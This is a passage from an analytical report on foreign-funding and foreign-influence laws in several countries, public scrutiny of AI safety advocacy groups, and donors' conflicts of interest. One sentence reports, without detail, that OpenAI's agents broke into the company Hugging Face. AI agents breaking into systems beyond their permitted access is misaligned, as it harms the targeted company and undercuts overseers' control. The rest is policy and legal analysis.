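Orbán's government took a different approach in December 2023, setting up a Sovereignty Protection Office to identify people and organisations that served foreign interests, "in particular using foreign support", and could influence voters or democratic processes (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-829/24*, 2026). The same law made it a crime to pay for an election campaign with foreign money.

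A non-profit with an American grant didn't have to register with the Office or ask its permission. But the Office could investigate the group, demand information and publish a report accusing it of working against Hungary. The Office couldn't fine anyone, so the damage came from the investigation and the report. A paper urging Hungary to support strict AI rules could have been enough to attract the Office's attention if the government disliked those rules.

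Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office does not appear to have targeted any AI group. It investigated opposition parties, Transparency International Hungary and the news site Átlátszó, according to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026). In a first-instance ruling, a Budapest court later found the Office liable for damaging Átlátszó's reputation.

The Commission also sued over this law. In February 2026 Juliane Kokott, an advocate general who advises the Court of Justice, concluded in a non-binding opinion that it broke EU law. She thought the threat of an investigation and a stigmatising report could lead journalists and publishers to censor themselves (Wahl 2026, *Hungary*). She also found that the Office's powers interfered with freedom of association and lawyer-client confidentiality.

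Orbán lost the election in April 2026, and on 30 June the new parliament voted to abolish the Office. Human Rights Watch called this a positive step in *Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026), though as of 2 July the president had not signed the law and the Court had not ruled. The International Press Institute, in *Hungary*, expects the abolition to end the EU case. But the case could continue unless the Commission withdraws it, because the Court usually judges a country by the law in force when the Commission's deadline for changing it ran out. A judgment would clarify whether other governments can investigate groups over foreign support without requiring them to register.

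Slovakia came close to copying Hungary's 2017 law. A 2024 draft would have made non-profits that received more than €5,000 a year from abroad call themselves organisations "with foreign support". Members of parliament removed the label before they passed the law in April 2025. The final version required non-profits to file a yearly statement of their income and donors, both Slovak and foreign, and authorities could fine groups that didn't file. The AI non-profit would have had to report its American grant, but it would have had no special status. Slovakia's Constitutional Court struck the law down in December 2025, so the group doesn't have to file now.

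### Britain, Australia and Canada

**Britain.** The National Security Act 2023 created the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme. A person must register within 28 days of agreeing to carry out political influence activities in Britain at the direction of a foreign power. These activities include lobbying ministers, members of parliament or senior officials, some public campaigning, and handing out money for political purposes. A foreign power can be a head of state, a government, a public authority or a governing party.

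A private foundation is none of these, so the AI group has nothing to register. An American government grant would require registration only if the government also directed the group's lobbying. Failure to register is punishable by up to two years in prison.

A stricter tier applies to countries that ministers consider a particular risk. When the scheme began in July 2025, only Russia and Iran were on it. The tier covers almost any activity that one of those governments directs, political or not, and offences under it carry a maximum sentence of five years.

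The British government's original bill would have required people to register political work for any foreign organisation, including a charity or a company. After charities, universities and businesses complained, the government limited the main tier to foreign powers in 2023. Under the original bill, a London think tank would have had to register if an American foundation asked it to lobby ministers on AI.

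Australia's Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme Act 2018 requires people to register within 14 days if they lobby or campaign on behalf of a "foreign principal". Foreign principals include foreign governments, companies and individuals closely tied to those governments, and foreign political organisations. Someone who deliberately avoids registering can go to prison for up to five years.

The last category makes Australia's law harder to predict than Britain's, because a foreign political organisation can be a private group that "exists primarily to pursue political objectives". A foundation that mostly funds research and charities probably doesn't fit that description, but an American campaign group that lobbied for AI laws might, even if it had never taken money from a government.

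Australian officials have already scrutinised a local group's work with a private American one. In 2019 they ordered LibertyWorks, a Queensland think tank, to hand over documents about a conference it had organised with the American Conservative Union. LibertyWorks challenged Australia's foreign influence transparency scheme as a violation of the constitutional freedom of political communication, but lost in the High Court in 2021 by five judges to two. An Australian AI safety group planning a joint conference with a campaigning organisation like FLI would have good reason to take legal advice first.

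The group would also have to be acting on the foreign organisation's behalf. This can include acting under an "arrangement" with it, so the wording of a grant agreement matters. A general grant to a group with its own goals is fairly safe, but an agreement that listed the ministers the group should meet would be much riskier.

**Canada.** Parliament passed the Foreign Influence Transparency and Accountability Act in June 2024. It covers people who agree to communicate with public office holders, spread political information or distribute money "under the direction of or in association with" a foreign principal. They have 14 days to register. "In association with" is a looser test than Britain's, because two parties can be associated without either directing the other.

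In Canada, a foreign principal must be a foreign state or a body tied to one, so a private American foundation doesn't qualify, however closely it works with a Canadian AI group. The most serious offences carry up to five years in prison, a fine of up to 5 million Canadian dollars, or both. In July 2026, India's Press Information Bureau described Canada's registry as "still being implemented", two years after Parliament approved it.

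These laws can treat the same donor differently. A grant from Vitalik Buterin, who is Canadian, would be domestic money if it went to a think tank in Ottawa. The same grant would be foreign but exempt if it went to a group in London, and foreign and subject to approval if it went to one in New Delhi.

### Georgia and China

Georgia passed two relevant laws in April 2025. One, the Foreign Agents Registration Act, is largely a translation of the American FARA, and the governing party, Georgian Dream, defended it on that ground. A private foundation can therefore be a foreign principal, and a person who deliberately fails to register as its agent can go to prison for up to five years.

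If Georgian officials read the text as American courts do, the AI group wouldn't be an agent, because the foundation doesn't direct its work. But Congress and American judges narrowed FARA over several decades, and Georgia adopted the wording without that history. Its courts can decide that a grant for advocacy is a "request". A 2024 Georgian law already required non-profits to register if they got more than a fifth of their income from abroad.

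Georgia's second law of 2025, which amended the Law on Grants, makes the question of agency almost irrelevant. A foreign donor needs the government's consent before it makes a grant, and a local group can't accept the money without it. The fine is twice the value of the grant, so a group that took €300,000 without approval would owe €600,000. In January 2026 Georgian Dream announced plans to add prison sentences of up to six years.

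The law applies no matter what the group wants the money for. A foundation would have to ask a government for permission to fund people who might criticise that government's AI policy. Officials could refuse for political reasons without having to show that the group was anyone's agent.

China controls the donor more than the recipient. Under a law in force since January 2017, an overseas foundation or other non-profit that wants to work in mainland China must either register a representative office with the police or work with a Chinese partner on a temporary project of up to a year. To register, it first needs an approved Chinese body to agree to supervise it. For a temporary project, the Chinese partner must file with the police in advance. A Chinese group can't take money for activities from a foreign non-profit that has done neither.

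This can work for donors whose projects the government wants. The Gates Foundation registered a Beijing office under the supervision of the national health ministry. The AI group's plan would be much harder to get approved, because the law forbids overseas non-profits to carry out or fund "political activities", which it doesn't define. A workshop on how to test AI models might pass as technical cooperation, but a campaign to make ministers change a draft AI law probably wouldn't. Police can confiscate money for breaches of the law and, in serious cases, detain the people responsible for up to ten days.

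No AI safety group appears to have reported registering, failing to get approval or changing its plans under any of these national laws. This is expected in Britain and Canada, where private grants don't trigger the law. The absence of cases in Georgia and China is harder to interpret, because few AI safety groups work there on foreign grants and a foundation that decides not to apply for approval has no reason to announce it.

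### Is India's law like those of other democracies?

The Press Information Bureau compares the FCRA to the American, Australian, British and Canadian laws and to the EU's draft, which it calls "a comparable directive".

| Law | What triggers it | Does private money count? | Disclosure or permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU draft directive | Lobbying on behalf of a non-EU government | No | Disclosure |
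| Hungary, 2017 law (repealed) | Foreign donations above a threshold | Yes | Disclosure, with a compulsory label |
| Hungary, sovereignty law of 2023 (parliament voted to abolish its Office) | Suspected work for foreign interests | Yes | Neither, but investigation and public reports |
| Slovakia, 2025 law (struck down) | Income from any donor | Yes, Slovak or foreign | Disclosure |
| Britain, FIRS | Political work directed by a foreign power | No | Disclosure |
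| Australia, FITS | Political work for a foreign government or political organisation | Only from some political groups | Disclosure |
| Canada, FITAA | Political work with or for a foreign state | No | Disclosure |
| United States, FARA | Political work at a foreign principal's request or under its control | Yes, but a grant alone isn't enough | Disclosure |
| Georgia, FARA copy | The same relationship as in the American law | Yes, but a grant alone shouldn't be enough | Disclosure |
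| Georgia, Law on Grants | Any foreign grant | Yes | Permission |
| China, overseas NGO law | Activities or funding by an overseas non-profit | Yes | Permission |
| India, FCRA | Any foreign donation | Yes | Permission |

India's claim fails on both main points. None of the five laws the Bureau cites requires a group to get approval before accepting a grant, and all five depend on what the group does for the foreign party. Under the FCRA, the donation itself triggers the approval requirement, so a village clinic with an American donor needs approval just as an AI policy group does. The same clinic in Britain, Canada or Australia would not have to join a foreign-influence register. The closest matches to the FCRA are Georgia's Law on Grants and China's law, neither of which the Bureau mentions.

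The Bureau's comparison is stronger on penalties. The maximum prison sentence for an offence under the FCRA is five years, the same as in the United States, Australia and Canada. If India's parliament passes the 2026 Bill, the maximum will fall to one year, below even the two years under the British scheme. The Bureau is also right that democracies are passing more laws on foreign influence. But the survey it quotes, in which 81 percent of Europeans called covert foreign interference a serious problem, has little bearing on a grant that both sides have declared.

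European NGOs had warned that governments would use the EU's directive in this way. The Balkan Civil Society Development Network's *Transparency without stigmatisation* warned that authorities in the Western Balkans and Turkey might present the directive as European support for foreign-agent laws. The Indian government cited it in July 2026, more than four months before EU member states agreed on what they wanted it to contain.

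## Does this scrutiny weaken advocacy?

Scrutiny can weaken an advocacy group by reducing its funding, which leaves it less to spend on staff and research. Even if the group keeps its funding, scrutiny can make officials and the public less willing to believe it. After a country passes a restrictive law, foreign governments sharply cut their spending on human rights work there, but American foundations seem to react much less. In the most relevant experiment, foreign funding slightly damaged a group's reputation. None of this research is about AI groups.

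### Which governments restrict foreign money?

In OpenGlobalRights' *What drives the crackdown on NGOs, and how can it be stopped?*, Dupuy, Ron and Prakash report that 39 of the 153 low- and middle-income countries they studied passed laws restricting foreign funding for civil society between 1993 and 2012. The countries that passed these laws received an average of $750 million a year in foreign aid. A country that received $2.1 billion had a 6 percent greater chance of passing one, or 11 percent greater if it had also just held a competitive national election. The researchers think rulers see foreign-funded groups as allies of the opposition and move against them once an election is over.

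*The Assault on Civil Society* (Chaudhry, 2022) compares governments' use of restrictive laws and violence against activists, using data on all countries from 1990 to 2013. Governments were more likely to restrict groups' foreign funding and political activities when they faced closer elections, and more likely to use violence, which works faster, when they faced more protests. Chaudhry argues that laws provoke less anger at home and abroad because they look like ordinary regulation. In her data, 38 countries required government approval for foreign funding and 12 made the money pass through government banks, and India now does both.

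These results make the laws' effects harder to measure, because a government that restricts foreign funding may also be jailing journalists or rigging elections, and donors could be reacting to those abuses. The results don't show that a government without such a law would have attacked activists instead.

### Do donors leave?

In *Do donors reduce bilateral aid to countries with restrictive NGO laws?*, Dupuy and Prakash (2018) followed 134 countries from 1993 to 2012. They found that aid from individual foreign governments was 32 percent lower in the years after a restrictive law, even when they controlled for democracy and civil liberties. They concluded that donors cut aid because they had lost the local groups that delivered it, not simply to punish the government for becoming less democratic. But their figure covers all kinds of aid, so it can't show what happened to advocacy.

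In *The Effect of NGO Laws on Bilateral Aid Flows*, Right, Springman and Wibbels (2024) found that the governments that care most about democracy back down rather than push back against these laws. After a law passed, the donors that gave the largest share of their aid to democracy and human rights cut that aid by about 70 percent, or $3.3 million a year for the average donor-recipient pair. Other donors didn't change their democracy aid much, and spending on services such as health and education didn't fall consistently. But few donors left completely. Of 271 pairs of a democracy-minded donor and a recipient country, only 31 went five years without any democracy aid.

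Aid totals can also hide the damage to local groups. Ethiopia's 2009 law required groups working on rights to raise 90 percent of their money at home, and capped "administrative costs" at 30 percent of spending. Within two years, the number of local NGOs fell by 25 percent and the number working on human rights by 90 percent, according to *Donor Responses to Civil Society Repression*. Yet only two of the five most democracy-minded donors cut democracy aid to Ethiopia. Donors negotiated exemptions for international organisations and sent money through them instead.

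An AI funder could do something similar by paying a think tank in London to write about Indian AI policy. The funder's spending wouldn't fall, but Indian officials would hear from fewer Indians.

Governments also have diplomatic reasons to back down, which private foundations lack. The best evidence on foundations comes from Oelberger and Shachter's *National Sovereignty and Transnational Philanthropy* (2020), which examined 2,777 grants that 158 US foundations made to local NGOs in 124 countries between 2000 and 2012. Twenty-one of these countries passed restrictive laws between 2002 and 2010.

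Oelberger and Shachter compared the change in grants in countries that passed laws with the change in countries that didn't, because international giving was growing almost everywhere and a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. The average number of grants rose from 0.9 to 4.6 a year in countries that passed laws, and from 0.3 to 2.9 in the others. After adjusting for differences between countries and years, they found slightly more grants and funders than expected after the laws passed, but no clear change in the amount of money or in the share for human rights.

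The exceptions were in low-income countries, where foundations sent less money through American NGOs after a law passed. They also gave less to groups based in third countries, although that result didn't hold in every check.

Oelberger and Shachter suggest that foundations often "actively flout" the laws. That is too strong, because a foundation that gives to a properly registered group isn't flouting them. The sample is also small, with fewer than two grants per country per year, so a real decline could easily go unnoticed. It includes India's 2010 Act but only two years of grants after it, ending long before Parliament banned recipients from passing grants on.

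Foreign contributions to Indian groups have grown in more recent years even as fewer groups can receive them, so the totals do not show foreign donors leaving. But those totals combine money for advocacy with money for schools and clinics, and the Centre for Policy Research lost most of its income while the national total was growing. It is also hard to tell why so many FCRA registrations expired. Some groups may have feared being refused renewal, while others may have closed or stopped needing foreign money.

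A group may also turn down money because of who gives it. In 2025, 1,106 LGBTQ organisations in 138 countries chose between pairs of hypothetical grants that varied in donor, size, flexibility and paperwork. The donor's identity mattered most, and US government money put them off more than a large cut in grant size. An AI think tank in Brussels that feared a hostile headline could similarly refuse money from an effective altruist (EA) donor without anyone outside knowing.

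### Do people trust foreign-funded groups less?

*Foreign Agents?* (Efrat and Yair, 2024) tested this in Israel, where politicians had spent years attacking foreign-funded NGOs. In January 2023, 2,613 people read a short description of NGOs with three real examples. The researchers randomly varied whether the examples were liberal or conservative and whether the text said most of the money came from Israelis or from abroad. Respondents then rated statements such as "NGOs promote foreign interests and not the interests of Israeli society".

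On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most negative, NGOs scored 0.48 with Israeli funding and 0.54 with foreign funding, a real but small difference. Foreign funding didn't increase support for restrictions, which was 0.61 in both cases. For liberal NGOs, it made almost no difference whether the foreign money came from European governments, the US government or private donors.

Respondents cared much more about whether an NGO was on their own political side:

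| Respondents | Negative view of liberal NGOs | Negative view of conservative NGOs |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Right-wing | 0.65 | 0.47 |

These gaps are two and a half to three times as large as the effect of foreign funding. People also wanted tougher restrictions on groups from the other side.

This suggests that being seen as aligned with one party would hurt AI safety groups more than having a foreign donor. When Trump administration officials attack EA billionaires, their claim that the billionaires support Democrats may do more damage than any claim about foreign interests.

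The Israeli result could understate the harm elsewhere. Many respondents had probably heard for years that NGOs took foreign money, so they may have learned little from one more sentence about it. The private donors in the text were also anonymous, and a famous billionaire with investments in AI might provoke a stronger reaction.

Accusations of a secret foreign plot are more damaging. In 2020 and 2021, about 5,200 American and Canadian adults read about an imaginary protest against an oil pipeline. Some also read that intelligence agencies believed Russia, Norway or Saudi Arabia had secretly helped the protesters. This raised the share who strongly agreed with arresting the protesters by about 7 percentage points in the United States and 8 in Canada. The country and the type of help, money or training, made little difference.

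The people who cared most about the environment reacted more strongly to the accusation than those who cared less, perhaps because they felt betrayed. But it didn't change people's views on environmental policy. If people respond the same way to AI advocacy, a story about a secret foreign donor could ruin one advocacy group without making anyone less worried about AI. However, the experiment described covert help from a foreign state, while grants from Jaan Tallinn or Coefficient Giving are privately funded and mostly public knowledge.

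Hostile governments can also put off potential donors. In *Why Donors Donate*, Chaudhry, Dotson and Heiss (2024) asked 1,016 American adults to choose between charities with different features. Criticism or a crackdown by the host government made people less willing to give, although the researchers had expected them to rally to the charities under attack. Charities that published their finances and had regular outside audits were largely protected from this. The main effects were around 10 percentage points, which would matter a lot to a charity that depends on small donations. Most AI safety groups don't depend on them, and a donor like Tallinn can pay someone to check the accusations.

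### What the AI Act can and can't show

In late 2022 Politico portrayed the Future of Life Institute (FLI) as a lobby group backed by Elon Musk. Two years later the EU had an AI Act that imposed duties on general-purpose models, as FLI had wanted. If the story was meant to discredit FLI, it didn't stop those duties from becoming law.

The Politico story may still have hurt FLI somewhat. If negotiators weakened the duties at the end, as Corporate Europe Observatory maintains, FLI might have prevented some of that with better press coverage. Nobody knows what the Act would have said without the story.

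Others also wanted these duties, and France had proposed them before the story appeared. ChatGPT came out around the same time as the story and made it much harder to argue that a law on AI should ignore general-purpose models. Many of FLI's proposals could have passed even if it had lost all its influence in 2023.

The criticism was also fairly mild, and no official threatened FLI's funding or registration. The Act's outcome is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a group under formal investigation.

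Meeting records are slightly more informative. They show that The Future Society, which gets some of its money from FLI, was still meeting senior Commission officials about the AI Act in 2023 and 2024, so the early criticism of Silicon Valley money had not ended all access for groups that took it. But that criticism wasn't aimed at The Future Society, and the records don't show which officials declined to meet.

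Interviews with the people who negotiated the Act would help answer this. An adviser might remember dropping an FLI amendment because of the Musk connection, or might never have read the story.

### The $48 million in American elections

AI safety groups and individual donors have spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races in the 2026 election cycle, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). One of the groups, Guardrails Alliance, has raised $11.7 million between its super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) and an affiliated non-profit. Curi's article appeared in October, three weeks after allies of President Trump opened what she calls a "new front" against Anthropic and EA-linked safety advocates.

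The attacks haven't frightened all the donors away. However, the $48 million covers the whole cycle, and much of it was probably spent or promised before the harshest attacks, which came near the end. Sacks had complained about EA billionaires in November 2025, but few donors would have taken that as a legal threat.

Attacks can also make people give more. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's EA community, told Curi that he started giving because of Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by technology executives and investors. He worried that politicians would be afraid to speak about AI if a "deep-pocketed and ruthless" group might go after them. If attacks on safety advocates affect other donors the same way, some of the $48 million was given because of the scrutiny and so isn't evidence that the scrutiny had no effect.

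Spending also doesn't guarantee influence, because a candidate who takes the money could lose, or win and ignore the donor. Guardrails Alliance has already upset some Democrats by opposing members of their party. Those Democrats fear this could elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI.

The figure is almost irrelevant to foreign funding. US law bars foreign citizens from contributing to American elections unless they are permanent residents, so Tallinn and Buterin couldn't legally have supplied this money from abroad. An increase in an American millionaire's donations to candidates doesn't show whether a charity with an Estonian donor has become more cautious.

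### Why AI groups might react differently

Most research on restrictive laws concerns human rights and development groups. AI safety groups differ from them in ways that could make scrutiny either more or less harmful.

AI safety groups depend on very few donors, who are rich and committed and, unlike governments, have no diplomatic relations to protect. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments have grown enormously while politicians have attacked EA, so the field as a whole isn't short of money. But a think tank that gets most of its budget from one foundation could collapse if that foundation decided the think tank's country had become too risky. The foundation could easily withdraw from one country while increasing its worldwide spending.

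Many AI policy groups have small staffs. One person working full-time on registrations, audits and legal checks is a quarter of the staff at a four-person think tank, but half a percent at a charity with 200 employees. A disclosure law can therefore reduce how much a small group publishes, even if it never blocks a grant.

AI groups mostly try to persuade specialists. An official at the AI Office can judge a model-testing proposal on its technical merits, so Israeli voters' views about NGOs may be a poor guide to how such officials react. But officials also have careers to protect. After MLex reported that many of the Office's safety staff had links to EA, some of those staff might prefer not to be seen with an EA-funded group, even if its paper was good.

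Governments have usually restricted groups that they thought could help the opposition win power. By that standard, a movement that spends $48 million on elections looks like much more of a threat than a think tank that writes about model evaluations, even if the money is legal and goes to both parties. In the United States, the spending that makes AI safety advocates look resilient could also give their opponents a stronger motive to investigate them.

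## Is foreign money the right thing to object to?

Critics of AI safety funding usually mix four objections: that the donor is an outsider, is very rich, is hidden, or stands to profit from the policy. These objections call for different remedies, and one can apply to a donor when the others don't. For example, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic, so the objection about profit could apply to both, but only Moskovitz is from outside the EU.

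Two American organisations that lobby in Brussels are useful test cases for each objection. The Future Society is a Boston think tank that works on the AI Act, and Meta's lobbying office spends at least €10 million a year.

### Outsiders and other people's laws

The case against outsiders is that they don't have to live with the laws they try to influence. Europeans pay to enforce the AI Act, suffer if it fails and can vote out the politicians who wrote it. Moskovitz can fund a campaign from the United States to change the Act, and European voters can't remove him if the result is bad. The United States accepts this argument for its own elections and bars most foreign citizens from giving to candidates.

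The usual reply is that AI risks cross borders. If someone used an American model to help make a dangerous virus, the victims would not all be American. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) reports that two countries hold roughly 90 percent of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, so almost all other countries depend on rules made elsewhere. In the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, an advisory body found that 118 countries had joined none of the international AI governance efforts in its sample, and it wanted people affected by the technology to have a meaningful role in decisions about it.

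But having a stake in a law doesn't give someone a right to lobby over it. European farm subsidies affect farmers in Kenya, who can ask their own government to negotiate but get no vote in the European Parliament. If a stake were enough, the Chinese government and every Meta shareholder could claim one in the AI Act. The argument also fits these donors poorly, because American billionaires can already vote in the country where most of the leading AI companies are. The people with the best claim to be heard live in those 118 countries, and few of them can afford to fund a think tank in Brussels.

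A better reply is that lobbying isn't voting. A donor can pay for a paper on model testing, but European officials are free to ignore it, and they may want to read it regardless of who paid. This argument is fairly convincing for published research, but less so when the money pays for staff inside the government, as it did with the fellows in Washington.

A ban on foreign grants, or a permission law like India's, would be a poorly targeted remedy. Tallinn lives in Estonia, according to Longterm Wiki, so he could keep funding European groups while an identical grant from Moskovitz became illegal. European researchers would also lose money for work they had chosen to do. Groups could instead disclose which countries their large donors come from, which would cost them almost nothing and let officials judge for themselves how much the funding matters.

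### The power of a large fortune

The Campaign Legal Center, an American election-law non-profit, makes the best recent case against rich donors, although its target is the AI industry. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), it says that AI companies, executives and investors have given more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. It argues that spending on this scale can determine who is able to run for office and which laws the winners support, and can drown out the public's views.

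The principle applies to philanthropists too. A person shouldn't get more say over AI policy because they co-founded Facebook, even if they want to use that influence to protect everyone else. This is the most persuasive part of the complaint by Loi and colleagues that effective altruism (EA) has "outsized resources".

A wealthy donor can also make one opinion look like several. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME and the Guardian and pays their salaries. Its funders include Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. So the same donor could help pay for a think tank's report and for the journalist who covers it. The journalist may be fair, but a reader who sees a newspaper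 and a think tank agree would probably assume they had separate funders.

In defence of the donors, hardly anyone else pays for this work. Without them, the companies would face even less opposition in Brussels, where they already spend far more than the safety groups. Many of the rights groups that criticise EA money rely on foundations set up by George Soros and Pierre Omidyar. Rejecting all billionaire funding would mean rejecting much of European civil society.

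A cap would be the natural remedy, but its effect would depend on what it limited. A cap on donations to charities would hurt The Future Society but not affect Meta, which lobbies with its own revenue. A cap of €1 million on each organisation's lobbying would allow FLI's declared spending of €446,619 but force Meta to cut its spending by at least 90 percent. Meta could then try to pay trade associations and think tanks to lobby for it, so the cap would have to count that money as well.

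The Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision stands in the way of similar limits on election spending in the United States. The Campaign Legal Center wants to overturn the legal framework behind the decision.

### Hidden donors

An official who reads a paper from Meta can allow for Meta's interests. An official who reads one from The Future Society can't do the same for its largest donor in 2023, DALHAP Investments, because the register gives only the donor's name. Its owner might have no financial interest in AI, or might be a major investor in an AI company.

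But some donors have decent reasons to stay anonymous. They may not want hundreds of requests for money, or they may fear a government that dislikes the cause. The second worry is reasonable for anyone who funds critics of AI in the United States, where the president has promised to look for "BAD" actors and a published list of donors would make that search easier.

A disclosure threshold deals with most of this. The EU's highest court objected to a Hungarian law that exposed anyone who gave about €1,400 from abroad, but few people could object to naming the source of €750,000. The rule would need to require disclosure of the person behind a company or a donor-advised fund. It should also apply to European donors, because a German billionaire's secret gift is just as hard to assess as an American's.

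### What Tallinn and Moskovitz own

The most serious charge against a donor is that they fund advocacy that could make them richer. Tallinn led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic in May 2021, joined by Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was worth $965 billion by June 2026.

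The rise may have greatly increased Tallinn's fortune. The common estimate of about $900 million dates from 2019. Longterm Wiki now lists $3 billion to $10 billion or more as likely, because the old figure leaves out the growth of his Anthropic stake and his cryptocurrency gains. That range is very wide, and it comes from a reference wiki rather than from Tallinn's accounts.

There are personal ties too. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and later took a job at Anthropic (Fortune, 2025), where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX also had a large EA-linked stake in Anthropic, in which it had invested $500 million, but after FTX collapsed its bankruptcy managers sold the stake to help repay customers.

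An investor in Anthropic could gain from AI safety rules even if they raised Anthropic's costs, because the rules might drive out smaller competitors. If a law made every developer spend $50 million a year on testing, Anthropic could easily afford it, but a start-up with a budget of $30 million would have to close. The EU's rules leave less room for this because the strictest duties apply only to models trained with enormous amounts of computing power, which most start-ups can't afford anyway.

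Favouritism seems a more likely problem. A group whose donor owned Anthropic shares might criticise OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic, or it might support a test that Anthropic already passes. Nobody would have to give an order, since a director can guess what would annoy the person who pays half the salaries.

Greed alone doesn't easily explain Tallinn's record. He is a board member of FLI, which in 2023 called for a pause that would have applied to Anthropic too. Anthropic didn't sign FLI's letter, and told Semafor (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*) that its policy is not to sign petitions. A cynic could answer that a pause would have helped Anthropic catch up with OpenAI, but it would also have been a strange thing for an Anthropic investor to want if he cared mostly about the share price.

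In online discussions, Tallinn has described his policy as roughly investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that his wealth, and therefore his giving, will grow most if AI advances quickly, which is when the world will most need the money. He also thinks Anthropic would have raised the same amount without him, though he admits he hesitated because an investment could look like approval.

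Holding shares in AI companies works as a hedge. If a donor's shares triple in value during an AI boom, the donor can give three times as much to the groups trying to make the boom safe. But the groups' budgets then depend on the success of the companies they want to restrain. A rule that halved Anthropic's share price could also halve next year's grants.

The same dependence is spreading through the field. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan describes independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies as "becoming a derivative" of their valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, a safety non-profit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought Redwood in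 to help investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

A promise to give the money away, like the one Anthropic's co-founders have made, limits how much a shareholder can gain personally. But a foundation that holds Anthropic shares for charity still has more to spend when the price goes up.

The standard remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, in which the person with the conflict stays out of the decision. This works for narrow questions. Tallinn could leave the room when FLI's board discussed a complaint against Anthropic, and FLI says he is under the same conflict-of-interest policy as its other directors. Recusal doesn't work for the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, because almost every one of them affects Anthropic and he would have to sit out nearly every discussion of them.

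For broad questions like these, the donor would have to sell the shares or at least declare them. Selling should become easier, because in mid-November Anthropic was about to start trading on the Nasdaq, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff this week*.

### The UN's scientific panel

On 25 September 2026 the British outlet Byline Times (2026) reported that the United Nations had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest on its scientific panel on AI. The admission followed the outlet's reporting on the panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

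The concession was awkward for the UN. The panel's 40 members assess the evidence on AI for governments, and Secretary-General António Guterres had introduced it as the first "fully independent" global body of its kind, CTV News reported. He had also assured the members that their independence was "grounded in conflict-of-interest safeguards", according to a United Nations press release.

A tie to a funder is a fairly weak kind of conflict. If an investor in Anthropic has given money to a panel member's laboratory, the member would be swayed only if they expected a particular finding to upset the investor and the investor to cut the grant over it. Two other members have much closer ties to the industry. Joelle Barral is a research director at Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse is a scientist at a Microsoft lab, so their employers have a direct interest in what governments do with the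 panel's advice.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) had already noted in July, in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, that the panel named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. It also published no declarations of its members' interests. They stressed that this was "not evidence of capture", but found it unclear why the report put so much emphasis on catastrophic risk, which some of the panel's most prominent members study.

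Other scientific bodies already have ways to handle conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a committee reviews declarations in confidence. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish itemised declarations and set up a standing committee with rules on recusal. Recusal is far more practical on the AI panel than on FLI's five-person board, because a panel of 40 can do without the Google employee when it discusses Google's models.

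The disclosures in their own article are also an easy example. Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has taken money from the Omidyar Network. Readers can decide how much either matters.

Foreign private money isn't the only source of such conflicts. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, as co-president of LawZero, an AI safety non-profit. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) examines his work for the British government. Bengio chaired the government's international report on AI safety, and in 2025 the government announced a £720,000 contract, awarded without competition, for Mila, the institute he founded. He also joined the advisory board of a government research programme that funds a LawZero project he leads. Kahl objects that nobody has shown who checks these roles in combination,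 though he doesn't say that any of them was improper.

Byline Times has in the past confused a belief with a conflict of interest. In 2023 it published The Citizens' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, which warned both that private interests might influence a British government body and that some of its members were effective altruists. A scientist can declare a grant or withdraw from discussions it affects, but it is hard to see what a scientist should do about holding effective altruist beliefs.

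### The think tank and the tech company

| Objection | The Future Society | Meta's Brussels office |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Yes: at least 59 percent of its 2023 budget came through American organisations | Yes |
| Very rich | Yes, for several donors | Yes |
| Hidden source | Partly: nobody outside knows who owns DALHAP | No, though Meta may also pay think tanks that share its views |
| Financial gain | Indirectly: Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic, has backed it | Yes |

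Anyone who objects to The Future Society because its money is American should object to Meta for the same reason. Unlike the think tank, Meta is bound by the AI Act, and it is fair to hear from a company before imposing duties on it. That justifies a meeting or a written submission, but hardly €10 million a year of lobbying.

Only the last two objections distinguish the organisations. One applies more to The Future Society, whose funding is more obscure, and the other to Meta, which has far more to gain. Corporate Europe Observatory investigates Meta and quotes safety groups as experts, so it evidently considers financial gain the more serious objection.

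A hidden donor and a financial stake are worse together than either is alone. Officials know that Meta wants lighter rules and can discount what it says. If DALHAP's owner turned out to hold a large stake in an AI company, officials would have read The Future Society's papers without discounting them. A small conflict that nobody knows about could mislead them more than Meta's obvious one. So it would be useful for safety groups to declare their main donors' AI shares as well as their names, which the EU register doesn't require.

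### What the groups do about it

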